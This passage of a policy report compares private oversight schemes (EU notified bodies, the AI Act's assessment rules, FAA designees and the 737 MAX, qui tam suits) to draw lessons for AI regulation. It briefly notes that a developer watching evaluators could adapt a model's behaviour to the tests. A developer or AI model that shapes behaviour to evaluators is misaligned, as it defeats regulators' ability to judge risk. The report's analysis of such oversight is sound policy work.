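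These rules reduced the number of notified bodies. Roughly 80 covered medical devices when the scandal broke, and all had to apply again to work under the MDR. About 20 had been designated when it took effect. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a series of surveys for the Commission, counted 39 in March 2023 and 53 in March 2026, including one that may assess only laboratory tests.

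Meanwhile, manufacturers needed new certificates even for devices that had been on sale for years. By March 2023 they had filed 10,818 applications and the notified bodies had issued 2,951 certificates. By February 2026 the totals were 32,898 and 18,010. The certifiers were clearly far behind in the early years, although the difference between the totals is not an exact measure of the backlog, because one application can lead to several certificates and some applications fail or only concern changes to an existing certificate.

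Waiting times were long too. According to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, which summarises results from August 2025, 60 percent of notified bodies took 13 to 18 months to certify a quality system together with a product, and another 29 percent took 19 to 24 months. Manufacturers accounted for part of the wait, since they had the file for an average of 58 percent of the time while they answered questions or supplied missing documents.

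The EU responded by extending the transition periods several times because the notified bodies lacked capacity, as A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* explains. Old certificates, which were due to run out by May 2024, can now remain valid until the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others, if the manufacturer has applied for a new one. So for years after PIP, many patients received devices approved under the system that had approved PIP. Letting the old certificates expire may have been worse, since hospitals would have run out of some devices.

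The shortage has since eased. *Medical Device Survey 2025* (Team-NB, 2026), from an association of certifiers whose members hold about four-fifths of the market, shows that they issued 4,270 MDR certificates in 2025, down from 4,810 in 2024. New applications fell from 6,396 to 5,043. *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the bodies now employ fewer people because they have less work. Later deadlines probably contributed to the decline by letting manufacturers postpone their applications. If so, the work may return as 2027 and 2028 approach, after some staff have left.

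It's hard to tell how strict the surviving certifiers are. By February 2026 they had refused fewer than 1,000 applications, about 3 percent. In the survey that IPN describes, 39 percent of refusals were for incomplete applications and 26 percent were for products outside the body's designation. Neither reason has much to do with the safety of the device. The low refusal rate could mean that manufacturers fix the problems certifiers find, or that captured certifiers don't look for problems.

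The Commission has concluded that the repair went too far in some respects. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), in *Medical devices*, describes an official evaluation that blamed the rules for unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays for patients. On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed changes that would reduce the certifiers' role:

- Some reusable surgical instruments, software and other devices would move to lower risk classes. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) notes that devices in the lower class would no longer need a notified body.
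- Certificates would generally have no expiry date, although certifiers would still carry out reviews and audits according to risk, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum*.
- Certifiers would have to finish each assessment within a maximum time. Manufacturers could also agree certain product changes with them in advance, as RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR* reports.

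TMF, a German medical research association, reports expected savings of €3.3 billion a year from the plan. The industry lobby MedTech Europe welcomed it but wanted it to go further. According to a European Parliament summary, certifiers would face more supervision, for which the EU would need extra money. A few days before the plan, the Commission published draft rules on how notified bodies organise their assessments. Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026) describes these rules as part of the same effort to streamline procedures.

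More public supervision of fewer private checks makes sense for a small regulator, because its officials can concentrate on the certifiers that matter most. The time limits are riskier. PIP's design passed in 19 days, and a deadline gives certifiers another reason, besides keeping the customer happy, not to ask more questions.

### Which AI systems need a certifier

The AI Act applies this system of standards, notified bodies and CE marks to high-risk AI systems, but leaves most of the assessment to the companies themselves. High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices and lifts, where the AI is the product or a safety component of it and the product needs an outside assessment. The second is AI for listed sensitive uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, hiring, credit scoring and policing.

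| AI system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| AI in a product that already needs a certifier, such as many medical devices | The product's notified body, as part of its usual assessment |
| Biometric systems: remote identification, sorting people by biometric traits, emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them; otherwise a notified body |
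| Other listed uses, such as hiring, exam grading or credit scoring | The provider |
| General-purpose models | Nobody, although the Commission can evaluate a model itself |

A public authority does the certifier's job when police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment. A provider that assesses its own system checks its quality system and technical documentation against the Act, signs the declaration and applies the CE mark. This is self-regulation at the point of sale, backed by government standards and the threat of fines. An employer buying software to rank job applicants can't infer from the CE mark that anyone outside the seller has examined the software.

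Harmonised standards therefore matter even more here than for medical devices, because a biometric provider that follows them can avoid the notified body altogether. The standards organisations were late with the AI standards, which was one of the main reasons the EU postponed the high-risk rules in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Systems already on sale by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

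The Omnibus also narrowed the AI Act's scope. It removed machinery from the products directly subject to the Act's requirements, so any AI requirements for machines will have to come through machinery law. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. The Commission may also lift particular requirements where a product law already protects people equally well. The Commission had wanted to treat medical devices like machinery, but the Council and Parliament refused, according to the German law firm Gleiss Lutz. AI medical devices stay fully under the Act and will be the largest test of whether existing certifiers can assess AI.

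Those certifiers have to apply for an AI designation by 28 January 2028, only about six months before the rules for regulated products begin. By comparison, only about 20 bodies were ready four years after the MDR was adopted. The Omnibus reduces the risk of another queue. A body that already certifies products such as medical devices can assess the AI inside them before it has the new designation, as long as its national authority has checked its independence, integrity and in-house competence against the AI Act. A body that works under several product laws has to apply only once.

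The designation specifies the product law or biometric use that the body may handle and the technology, with separate codes for rule-based systems, for machine learning on images, text or sound, and for generative AI. The list of codes has none for hiring, credit scoring or any other use outside biometrics, because no certifier will assess those.

In one small area, the Omnibus changes the relationship between the certifier and its customer. The AI Office now supervises systems built into very large online platforms, as well as those built on their provider's own general-purpose model. If a system in either group needs outside assessment, as mostly biometric systems do in practice, the provider applies to the Commission. The Commission assigns the job to a notified body, which works on its behalf, and the Commission can end the arrangement immediately if the work is inadequate. The provider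 still pays the body directly but can no longer reward a lenient one with repeat business, because the Commission decides who gets the next job. PIP, by contrast, could have left TÜV for any other designated certifier in Europe. In the formula, V falls because the certifier no longer risks losing its customer by writing a harsh report, and L rises because it could lose all its work from the Commission.

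### Outside experts and general-purpose models

There are no notified bodies for general-purpose models. The Act requires developers of the most capable models, which it classes as posing systemic risk, to evaluate them and reduce the risks, and the Commission checks afterwards. The Commission can evaluate a model if the developer's documents aren't enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an evaluation by sending the AI Office a formal alert. The Commission can appoint experts to evaluate the model, including members of this panel, and can fine a developer that refuses access.

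The Commission set out its access rights in a draft regulation of 12 March 2026. Besides the programming interface and source code, the draft covers the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the servers it runs on, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission could also order the developer to switch off any logging that would let the developer follow the tests. Otherwise the developer could watch the evaluators work and adapt the model's behaviour to them, much as PIP's staff ruined TÜV's inspections by hiding the gel.

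In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomes these powers on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, but finds the rules on the experts' independence weak. The draft's criteria cover shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts over the previous 12 months. They leave out research funding, free computing power and seats on advisory boards, which are common ties between AI companies and the people who study their models. The Commission would only have to take the criteria into account, and experts wouldn't have to declare their interests. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and the EU's food safety agency requires declarations covering the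 previous five years.

Uuk proposes adapting these rules for AI because so few people can evaluate a frontier model. Current ties to any developer would be banned immediately, but past ones would be ignored until August 2028 so that engineers can leave the companies and become evaluators. After that, a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous 12 months would disqualify an expert. Evaluators would also have to wait a year before joining a developer, to discourage them from writing favorable reports in the hope of a job. This seems a reasonable compromise for the first few years. The people who know best where a developer might hide a problem have mostly worked for one, and a rule that excluded them could leave the Commission with experts who are independent but unable to find problems.

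The draft also does not require evaluation results to be published. If the Commission found a model unsafe, other regulators and the developer's customers might not learn of it. Uuk suggests publishing summaries without trade secrets.

Developers that sign the Code of Practice accept a different kind of outside evaluation. Its safety chapter commits them to having qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, as well as testing it themselves. The developer chooses the evaluators, and their reports go to the AI Office as part of a larger report on the model. Signatories also agree to give independent evaluators free access after release to help find risks that earlier tests missed.

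A signatory can skip the outside evaluation in two situations. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another model that has already been through the full process. The second is when the developer searched early enough, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable given the shortage of experts, but the developer judges whether candidates are qualified, and one that doesn't want outsiders in its systems could set strict requirements.

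The AI Office can ask why a signatory found no outside evaluator, and it can send its own experts to repeat an evaluation that looks too generous. These Commission evaluations are the closest thing to a back-check in the EU's rules for general-purpose models. They are also the only external check on a developer that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, unless it voluntarily hires outside evaluators.

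## Company staff who act for the regulator: FAA designees

Unlike notified bodies, which inspect other companies' products, many FAA designees inspect their own employer's products. This arrangement has helped a small agency certify a huge industry for decades, but it also contributed to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people.

### From appointed individuals to company units

An airliner needs several FAA certificates before it can carry passengers, including a type certificate, which approves the design, and an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. Subsection (d) of the U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates* (49 USC 44702) lets the head of the FAA, the Administrator, delegate the testing and inspection needed for a certificate, and even the job of issuing it, to a qualified private person, known as a designee. The Administrator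 can withdraw the delegation at any time for any reason and can reverse any decision a designee makes. Part 183 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out the detailed rules and calls designees "representatives of the Administrator".

Private people have inspected aircraft for the US government since at least 1927. In the 1940s the FAA's predecessor began appointing individual designees, such as engineers, factory inspectors and pilot examiners. When the aircraft industry grew rapidly in the 1950s, the agency began delegating to whole organisations, and by the 1980s it had separate programmes for manufacturers, repair stations and others. The FAA merged these into the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme in 2005 (FAA 2005), and existing participants had to move to it by November 2009.

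The FAA argued that its certification work had grown fivefold in 50 years, that a single programme would be easier to oversee, and that the organisations' approvals were as good as its own. Fourteen of the 36 commenters, including United Airlines and two aviation unions, opposed the plan. More than one thought the agency should hire inspectors instead. The FAA replied that the number of designees would not necessarily grow and that the programme involved no self-certification, since designees are legally distinct from their employers while they do delegated work.

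The US Government Accountability Office counted about 13,600 designees in 2004, including people who examine pilots, and estimated that designees did some 90 percent of the FAA's certification work. The number of individual engineering and manufacturing designees fell from 4,333 in May 2004 to 3,655 in November 2010, according to the Transportation Department inspector general's audit *FAA Needs To Strengthen Its Risk Assessment and Oversight Approach* (2011). These figures exclude staff at ODA companies, of whom Boeing alone had about 1,500. In 2018, four manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

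### How an ODA unit works

A company applying for an ODA sends the FAA a list of the functions it wants to perform, a description of its organisation and a draft procedures manual. If the FAA finds that the company has enough qualified people and experience, and that the delegation is needed, it approves the manual and issues a letter of designation. The company, now an ODA holder, sets up an ODA unit of at least two people, including an administrator. The unit may perform only the functions in the manual. The FAA can reserve some findings for itself, and the unit can't issue a certificate until the FAA has made them.

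The eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization*, the current text of part 183, also requires the company to give unit members enough authority to do the work and to make sure their other duties don't interfere. The company must audit the unit periodically, tell the FAA about unsafe conditions in products the unit has approved, and report within 48 hours any change that could affect its fitness.

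Suppose a unit member reviews test data for a new fuel pump and finds that the pump meets the rules. The FAA can examine all the data, spot-check a few calculations or accept the finding without checking it. Accepting it saves the most labour, and delegation is worthwhile only if the FAA does this most of the time.

Before the ODA programme, the FAA approved each designee. Under its 2009 policy, it instead approved a company's selection process and, usually after two years, let the company choose unit members alone. According to the 2011 audit, FAA engineers wanted one manufacturer to remove a unit member who had approved an aircraft's fuel system while ignoring part of the fuel system rules. The company disagreed, and the member kept approving data for the FAA for nearly a year before being suspended. The same manufacturer promoted a former designee into the unit's management, although FAA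 evaluations had recommended that this person never represent the agency again.

The ODA programme also changed whom designees talked to. An individual designee dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA, while at Boeing, managers and advisers stood between unit members and the agency's specialists. The purpose was reasonable, because questions from 1,500 people could have overwhelmed a small office. But under Boeing's procedures, unit members could contact the FAA directly only to clarify a documented method of showing compliance, and had to raise any other concern with the company first.

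A team of FAA engineers and inspectors oversees each ODA, according to the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*. The law firm Adams and Reese writes in *Organization Designation Authorization* that the team can limit what a company may do if its staff or experience is insufficient. The FAA may inspect the company at any time and suspend or terminate its ODA for any reason, and the company can't appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board. These powers are much stronger than the rules for notified bodies, which can choose customers across 27 countries.

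### How little the FAA checked

The FAA used its inspection powers sparingly. In 2015 it had about 700 engineers and 250 inspectors for more than 1,600 manufacturers, about 80 of which held ODAs. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015) examined six ODA companies and the FAA teams that oversaw them. These companies had 411 designated staff at their suppliers, 101 of them abroad. In fiscal 2014 the FAA reviewed 16 of the 411, or 4 percent. All 16 were in the United States and worked for one company. The FAA teams did not review the designated staff at a supplier that built whole fuselages.

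A checker stays honest only when b·L > V, where b is the back-check rate, L is the checker's loss if a lie is exposed, and V is what the checker gives up by being honest. With b at 4 percent, a designee's L has to be more than 25 times V. The real b was probably lower, because reviewing a designee does not mean repeating all of that person's inspections. V is also unusually large for designees, who can lose a promotion or a career at the company by annoying it, whereas an auditor usually loses one client among several.

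Sampling in the main factories was not much better. One FAA inspector, who was responsible for nearly 400 designated manufacturing staff, reviewed the work of nine, citing limited resources and travel. A statistically sound sample would have included almost 60. Across the six teams, 70 of the 159 FAA engineers and inspectors did not complete the minimum number of inspections, partly because they disagreed about what the minimum was.

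About half of the 123 findings from the FAA's audits of five ODA companies were minor, such as a company using its marketing name instead of its legal name on a document. One ODA company and the FAA took more than a year to close a case about informal notes left in a project folder. Meanwhile, four of the companies' own audits had recorded employees' concerns about undue pressure, and the FAA had no consistent way to follow up on them. Industry representatives also complained about the paperwork and wanted the FAA to concentrate on novel and critical designs.

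### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made it unstable in certain critical situations, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air.

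On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots fought to control the aircraft. The plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

Under the ODA programme, the FAA planned to delegate the certification of well-understood, low-risk designs and keep the novel and safety-critical ones. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS but later delegated these too. After the crashes, it commissioned a team of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review. The team found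 that the FAA had also let Boeing's unit accept about 40 percent of the project's certification plans, and saw little sign that other ODA holders had this privilege.

The FAA therefore had no independent way to judge the software. In 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The House committee concluded that FAA specialists would probably have noticed that MCAS could overpower other flight controls if they had known the details.

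A regulator that keeps only the risky items has to know which items are risky, and it usually learns this from the company. The committee found several cases in which Boeing had tried to withhold critical information from regulators, customers or pilots. Boeing's designees knew about some of the problems and raised them inside the company, but in several cases they did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. In the deterrence formula, d was high because the designees spotted the problems, but h was low because the FAA never heard about them.

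The FAA office that oversaw Boeing was too small to make up for this. It had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, of whom only six were senior. Each engineer had more than 60 designees to oversee. The office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, some of them new to the job. They also did certification work themselves, which left less time for oversight.

### Pressure on designees and on the regulator

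In November 2016, 39 percent of the designees in an internal Boeing survey said they had experienced undue pressure. They did not necessarily give in, and some may have counted ordinary arguments about deadlines as undue pressure. Other designees may have kept quiet because Boeing, the source of the pressure, also ran the survey. Even a much lower figure would be alarming, because the FAA accepts most of their findings without checking them.

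In a 2020 survey of the FAA's aviation safety employees, 54 percent of those in the aircraft certification service said the agency did not delegate appropriately, and 56 percent thought outside influence on the FAA was too strong and was affecting safety. The House committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, found that senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts on two safety questions, one about the 737 MAX's rudder cables and one about lightning protection on the 787. The report called this regulatory capture.

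Some of the closeness between the FAA and the industry was official policy. In 2012 a joint committee of the two recommended that the agency expand the ODA programme. Its co-chairs were an FAA manager and a Boeing employee who worked on the company's ODA. Asking the people who run a delegation programme for advice is sensible, but they had little reason to recommend a smaller one.

Penalties did little to counter the pressure either. By 2015 the FAA had 13 open enforcement investigations into Boeing, including some into misshapen fasteners and suppliers that falsified certification records. It settled all of them for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if Boeing broke the agreement. Boeing's gross profits from 2010 to 2015 exceeded $80 billion. The agreement also required the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA to stop advocating for the company, which they should never have been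 doing. In June 2019 the Washington Post reported that Boeing had missed some of its obligations, but the FAA had not demanded the extra money.

Delegation was not the only cause of the failure. The inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, and that the FAA's guidance did not properly cover new technology in an old aircraft model. More FAA inspectors applying the same guidance might have missed the same problem. In an earlier case, a 2013 battery fire on a Boeing 787, the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for a deficient design and the FAA for failing to notice it.

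### The 2020 reforms

Before the crashes, Congress was pushing the FAA to delegate more. A law of 5 October 2018, passed 24 days before the Lion Air crash, ordered the agency to "delegate fully" every function in an ODA holder's manual unless an inspection or investigation had shown a need for limits. It also told the FAA to help companies regain any authority they had lost. Congress removed these instructions in December 2020, when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, as the notes to the U.S. Code record. The Act also made several changes to how designees work:

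- The FAA may not delegate findings or safety assessments on a critical design feature of a large airliner until it has reviewed the company's assumptions about how people will react. Routine tasks are exempt.
- Since 2022 the FAA has had to approve new unit members at companies that design aircraft or engines, under the U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members*. This reverses the policy of letting companies choose alone.
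- The FAA must assign its own safety specialists as advisers to the unit members who make compliance findings at makers of large airliners and their engines.
- Neither the company nor the FAA may stop a unit member from talking to the agency's staff.
- A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with a unit member's work breaks the law and faces a civil penalty, under the U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*.

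The first change addresses the MCAS failure most directly, because Boeing had made faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond to the software. But it depends on somebody recognising that a feature is critical. The right to talk to the FAA may be more valuable in the long run, because it costs the agency almost nothing and lets it learn about problems it didn't know to ask about.

The ban on interference is weaker than it sounds. The U.S. Code defines interference as conflicting duties or "blatant or egregious" statements or behaviour, such as threats or harassment. It would be hard to prosecute a manager who quietly gives an uncooperative engineer a smaller raise. The Act also requires the FAA to audit each ODA unit, but only once every seven years, though the agency may do so more often.

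Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing as well. The panel's 24 members came from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines, manufacturers and elsewhere, and each recommendation needed the support of at least 18 of them. The FAA appointed the panel in January 2023 and it reported on 26 February 2024, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that reduced opportunities for retaliation against designees, but that managers could still retaliate, for example through pay or the order of layoffs.

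Other reviewers were also dissatisfied. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) quotes the inspector general's conclusion that "much work remains". Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that FAA offices were still understaffed and that designees still risked undue pressure. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) found that the FAA still struggled with allegations of undue pressure in Boeing's manufacturing, and made 16 recommendations on the FAA's oversight of production.

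### Taking authority back and returning it in stages

The FAA also took back some of the work it had delegated. In 2019, after the crashes, it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft. In 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production quality problems. Its own inspectors issued the certificates instead. Boeing kept its ODA for other functions, and in May 2025 the FAA renewed it for three years.

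The FAA began to return the authority on 29 September 2025 (FAA 2025). For some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks. This freed FAA inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and check whether mechanics followed the approved design. Over eight months, the FAA's findings on production quality were comparable whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates (FAA 2026). On 20 July 2026, the FAA let Boeing issue all certificates for both models again.

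Taking back one function gave the FAA a middle step on the enforcement pyramid. The agency could keep this penalty in place for years without suspending Boeing's whole ODA, which would have disrupted one of the world's largest aircraft makers. The penalty also gave Boeing something to earn back, and the FAA could easily withdraw the function again.

The alternating weeks also produced evidence that an ordinary audit can't. Both sides inspected aircraft from the same production lines in the same period, so if Boeing's designees had been lenient, they should have reported fewer problems than the FAA did. The FAA could therefore judge the designees against its own inspectors without knowing the true number of defects.

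The number of inspections limits what such a comparison can detect. Suppose, for illustration, that the FAA finds a certain fault in 10 percent of aircraft and the designees report it in 5 percent. If each side inspects 150 aircraft, the FAA finds about 15 faults and the designees 7 or 8. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if both were equally strict. With 300 aircraft each, it would happen about one time in fifty. But if the rates were 1 percent and 0.5 percent, each side would have to inspect more than 3,000 aircraft to reach the same confidence. The method therefore works better for common faults than for rare ones, which may be the most dangerous.

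There are other reasons not to take the result as proof. Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the findings and that its authority depended on them, so its designees had a strong incentive to be careful during the trial. That incentive is weaker now that Boeing has its authority back. Comparable findings could also mean that both sides miss the same things. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. At the time, the FAA was issuing every 737 MAX airworthiness certificate itself. An inspector at the end of the line can't see bolts behind a cabin wall, which supports the FAA's decision to move inspectors to earlier stages. The FAA also gave no counts in its announcement, so outsiders can't tell how close the two sets of findings were.

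A regulator copying the method could improve it with a few small changes. It could choose the weeks at random and announce them late, so that the company can't steer difficult aircraft into the weeks when it does the inspecting. It could also publish the counts. After the company regains full authority, the regulator could keep inspecting an occasional week itself, which would keep b above zero in the formula and preserve some of the incentive to be honest.

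AI developers release too few major models for a regulator to compare whole releases in this way, but they run many safety tests and investigate many incidents. Suppose a developer's staff judged whether each of 2,000 test results showed dangerous behaviour, and outside experts judged a random half of them without seeing the staff's answers. The regulator could accept the staff's judgements for the kinds of test where the two groups agreed, and keep using the experts for the rest. The comparison would not reveal dangers that neither group had thought to test for.

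### Expertise against pressure

The best argument for designees is that they know more about the product than any inspector the government could send. They work next to the people who design it and can see the files. Aviation authorities around the world delegate to manufacturers for this reason, and the practice has grown as aircraft have become more complex. In its response to the 2015 audit, the FAA said that aircraft production and repair would suffer unacceptable delays without the ODA programme.

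The FAA has also pointed to the safety record. US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, while carrying billions of passengers, and the rate of deaths had fallen by 95 percent over two decades. A system that produced mostly dishonest approvals could hardly have achieved this. But the record also reflects better pilots, maintenance and air traffic control, so it is not a clean test of delegation. It also counts only US airlines, so it leaves out the 346 people who died on foreign airlines in the 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified as safe. The House committee thought the good record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

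In 2017, FAA unions raised the more specific objection that a company with a lot of money at stake won't always make the right finding, and that audits months or years later are unlikely to catch the mistakes. By then, hundreds of aircraft with the same fault may be in service. The 737 MAX largely proved them right, although its problems arose before certification, when FAA engineers could still have intervened if anyone had told them what to look for.

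The evidence supports using designees for routine findings that the regulator can sample and compare with its own. It is much weaker for novel features whose failure could kill people, because the regulator has no experience to check the findings against and the company has the most to lose from delay. Congress made roughly this distinction in 2020. Applying it to frontier AI would leave a smaller share of the work to company employees than in aviation, since much of what matters about a new model is novel.

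Employees would still be a useful source of information. The internal safety teams that several AI companies have promised could resemble an ODA unit if a regulator approved their members, could remove them and guaranteed their right to report to it directly. Without these safeguards, the teams would be company staff checking their own employer, however good their access. Even with the safeguards, the regulator would need enough of its own experts to understand the reports. The FAA's office had 24 engineers for Boeing alone and still didn't learn how MCAS worked until an aircraft had crashed.

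## Whistleblowers who sue for the government: qui tam

Boeing's designees knew about some of the 737 MAX's problems, but they had little to gain from telling the FAA and could lose their careers. In other industries, American law pays insiders to speak up by letting them sue on the government's behalf. These are called qui tam suits, from a Latin phrase about someone who sues for the king as well as for himself, and the person who brings one is called the relator. Congress authorized these suits in the False Claims Act, which it passed during the Civil War, when suppliers were cheating the Union Army, and it strengthened the rewards in 1986.

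### How a False Claims Act case works

The relator's lawyer files the complaint under seal, so the company does not learn of it, and gives the Justice Department a written account of the evidence. The department then has 60 days to investigate. Judges often extend this period, and some cases stay secret for years.

The company is liable only if it knew its claim was false, or was reckless about whether it was true, and the falsehood mattered to the government's decision to pay. After investigating, the department either takes over the case or declines to join. If it declines, the relator can continue without it, usually with a law firm that works for a share of the winnings.

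A company that loses pays three times the government's loss, a penalty for each false claim ($14,308 to $28,619 after the 2025 inflation adjustment), and the relator's legal costs. The relator receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government joined the suit and 25 to 30 percent if it did not.

Suppose a company overcharges a federal health programme by $10 million through 200 false invoices, and the judge sets the penalty at $20,000 per invoice. The company owes $30 million in damages and $4 million in penalties. If the government joins the case and the relator's share is 20 percent, the relator gets $6.8 million and the government keeps $27.2 million. If the relator wins alone with a 28 percent share, the relator gets about $9.5 million and the government keeps about $24.5 million. The larger share makes up for a fall in the chance of winning from 70 to 50 percent without the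 government, but not for a larger fall, so most relators want the government to join.

Tripling the damages is important for deterrence. If the company only had to repay the $10 million, cheating would be profitable on average at any chance of detection below 100 percent. If it had to pay $34 million, cheating would lose money on average once that chance exceeded about 29 percent.

An employer may not fire, demote or harass a worker for trying to stop the fraud. A worker who suffers retaliation can sue for reinstatement, twice the lost pay and compensation for other harm. Other rules discourage opportunists. Only the first relator to file can claim a share, which also gives insiders a reason to file early instead of letting the damages grow. A judge can reduce the share of a relator who planned the fraud, and can make a relator pay the company's legal costs if the suit was clearly frivolous.

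### What the suits recover and deter

Relators filed a record 1,297 suits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics*. Their suits, including those from earlier years, produced $5.3 billion of the $6.9 billion the government won under the Act.

| | 2024 | 2025 | October 1986 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New qui tam suits | 980 | 1,297 | 18,253 |
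| Won in cases the government joined | $2.32bn | $3.05bn | $53.1bn |
| Won in cases it declined | $0.31bn | $2.29bn | $7.9bn |
| Awards to relators | $0.48bn | $0.33bn | $10.0bn |

The 2025 total overstates what the government has collected. Jones Day's *False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record $6.8 Billion in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) attributes about $2.8 billion of it to three verdicts that were still on appeal. The largest, $1.6 billion against the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary Janssen, came from a case the government had declined to join. Without that verdict, the 2025 total for such cases would have been about $0.7 billion. The appeals help explain why relators received 6 percent of recoveries in 2025, compared with 18 percent in 2024, because the department pays awards only on money it has collected.

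Cases that the department declined to join produced 13 percent of qui tam recoveries over the whole period. The department presumably joins the strongest cases, and its investigators and lawyers also make those cases easier to win. But it doesn't always choose well. In 2022, declined cases brought in $1.2 billion, compared with $0.8 billion from joined cases. Relators who could only send in tips could not have pursued the cases the department declined.

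None of this shows how much fraud goes undetected. Mendoza calculates in *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* that qui tam recoveries equal about 0.076 percent of federal spending. That could mean fraud is rare or that relators find little of it.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied fraud at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care, where qui tam rewards are often available, but only 14 percent in other industries. The economists found no evidence that the stronger incentives led to more frivolous suits. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

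Another economist, Jetson Leder-Luis, studied Medicare spending after successful whistleblower suits. Suits that settled for a total of $1.9 billion prevented roughly $19 billion of spending over the following five years. An average suit probably deters less, because the study covered only successful ones, but even a fifth of this effect would be worth more to the government than the settlements.

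Qui tam still takes a lot of public labour. The Justice Department has to investigate 1,297 new suits a year, including the weak ones, and whistleblowers' lawyers can do only part of that work.

### Rewards without a private right to sue

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, pays whistleblowers but doesn't let them sue in its place. Congress created the programme in 2010, after the financial crisis. If a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the whistleblower receives 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. Lawfare describes a Wall Street bank that paid a $415 million settlement. Three anonymous whistleblowers later received a combined $83 million, or 20 percent of the settlement. The SEC has paid out more than $2.2 billion in total.

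This arrangement helps a small regulator by letting it choose which tips to pursue, so it can ignore a weak tip without having to follow a lawsuit through the courts. But an overworked or captured agency can also ignore a good tip, and then the whistleblower gets nothing and the violation continues.

California has tried something closer to qui tam in employment law. Its Private Attorneys General Act of 2004 lets workers sue for penalties that otherwise only the state could collect, after giving the state a chance to act. Workers can sue even if the government has lost no money. The default penalty is $100 per worker per pay period, so a payslip error affecting 500 workers over 26 pay periods can cost an employer $1.3 million.

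Employers complained that lawyers used the law to extract settlements over technicalities, and business groups prepared a ballot measure to repeal it. They withdrew the measure in 2024 in exchange for a reform that gives workers 35 percent of the penalties instead of 25 percent, but generally lets them sue only over violations they suffered themselves. The reform also caps penalties at 15 percent of the normal amount for employers that took all reasonable steps to comply before receiving a complaint, and at 30 percent for those that take them soon afterwards. Under the 15 percent cap, the payslip mistake would cost at most $195,000. Legislators who want private suits in AI could learn from this that penalties that multiply automatically encourage suits over paperwork, and that a discount for firms that check themselves keeps some of the deterrence.

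### The constitutional challenge

Article II of the US Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must "take care" that the laws are faithfully executed. It also sets out who may appoint "officers of the United States". Critics of qui tam argue that relators do an officer's job, prosecuting on behalf of the country, without being appointed, and that the president can't properly control them.

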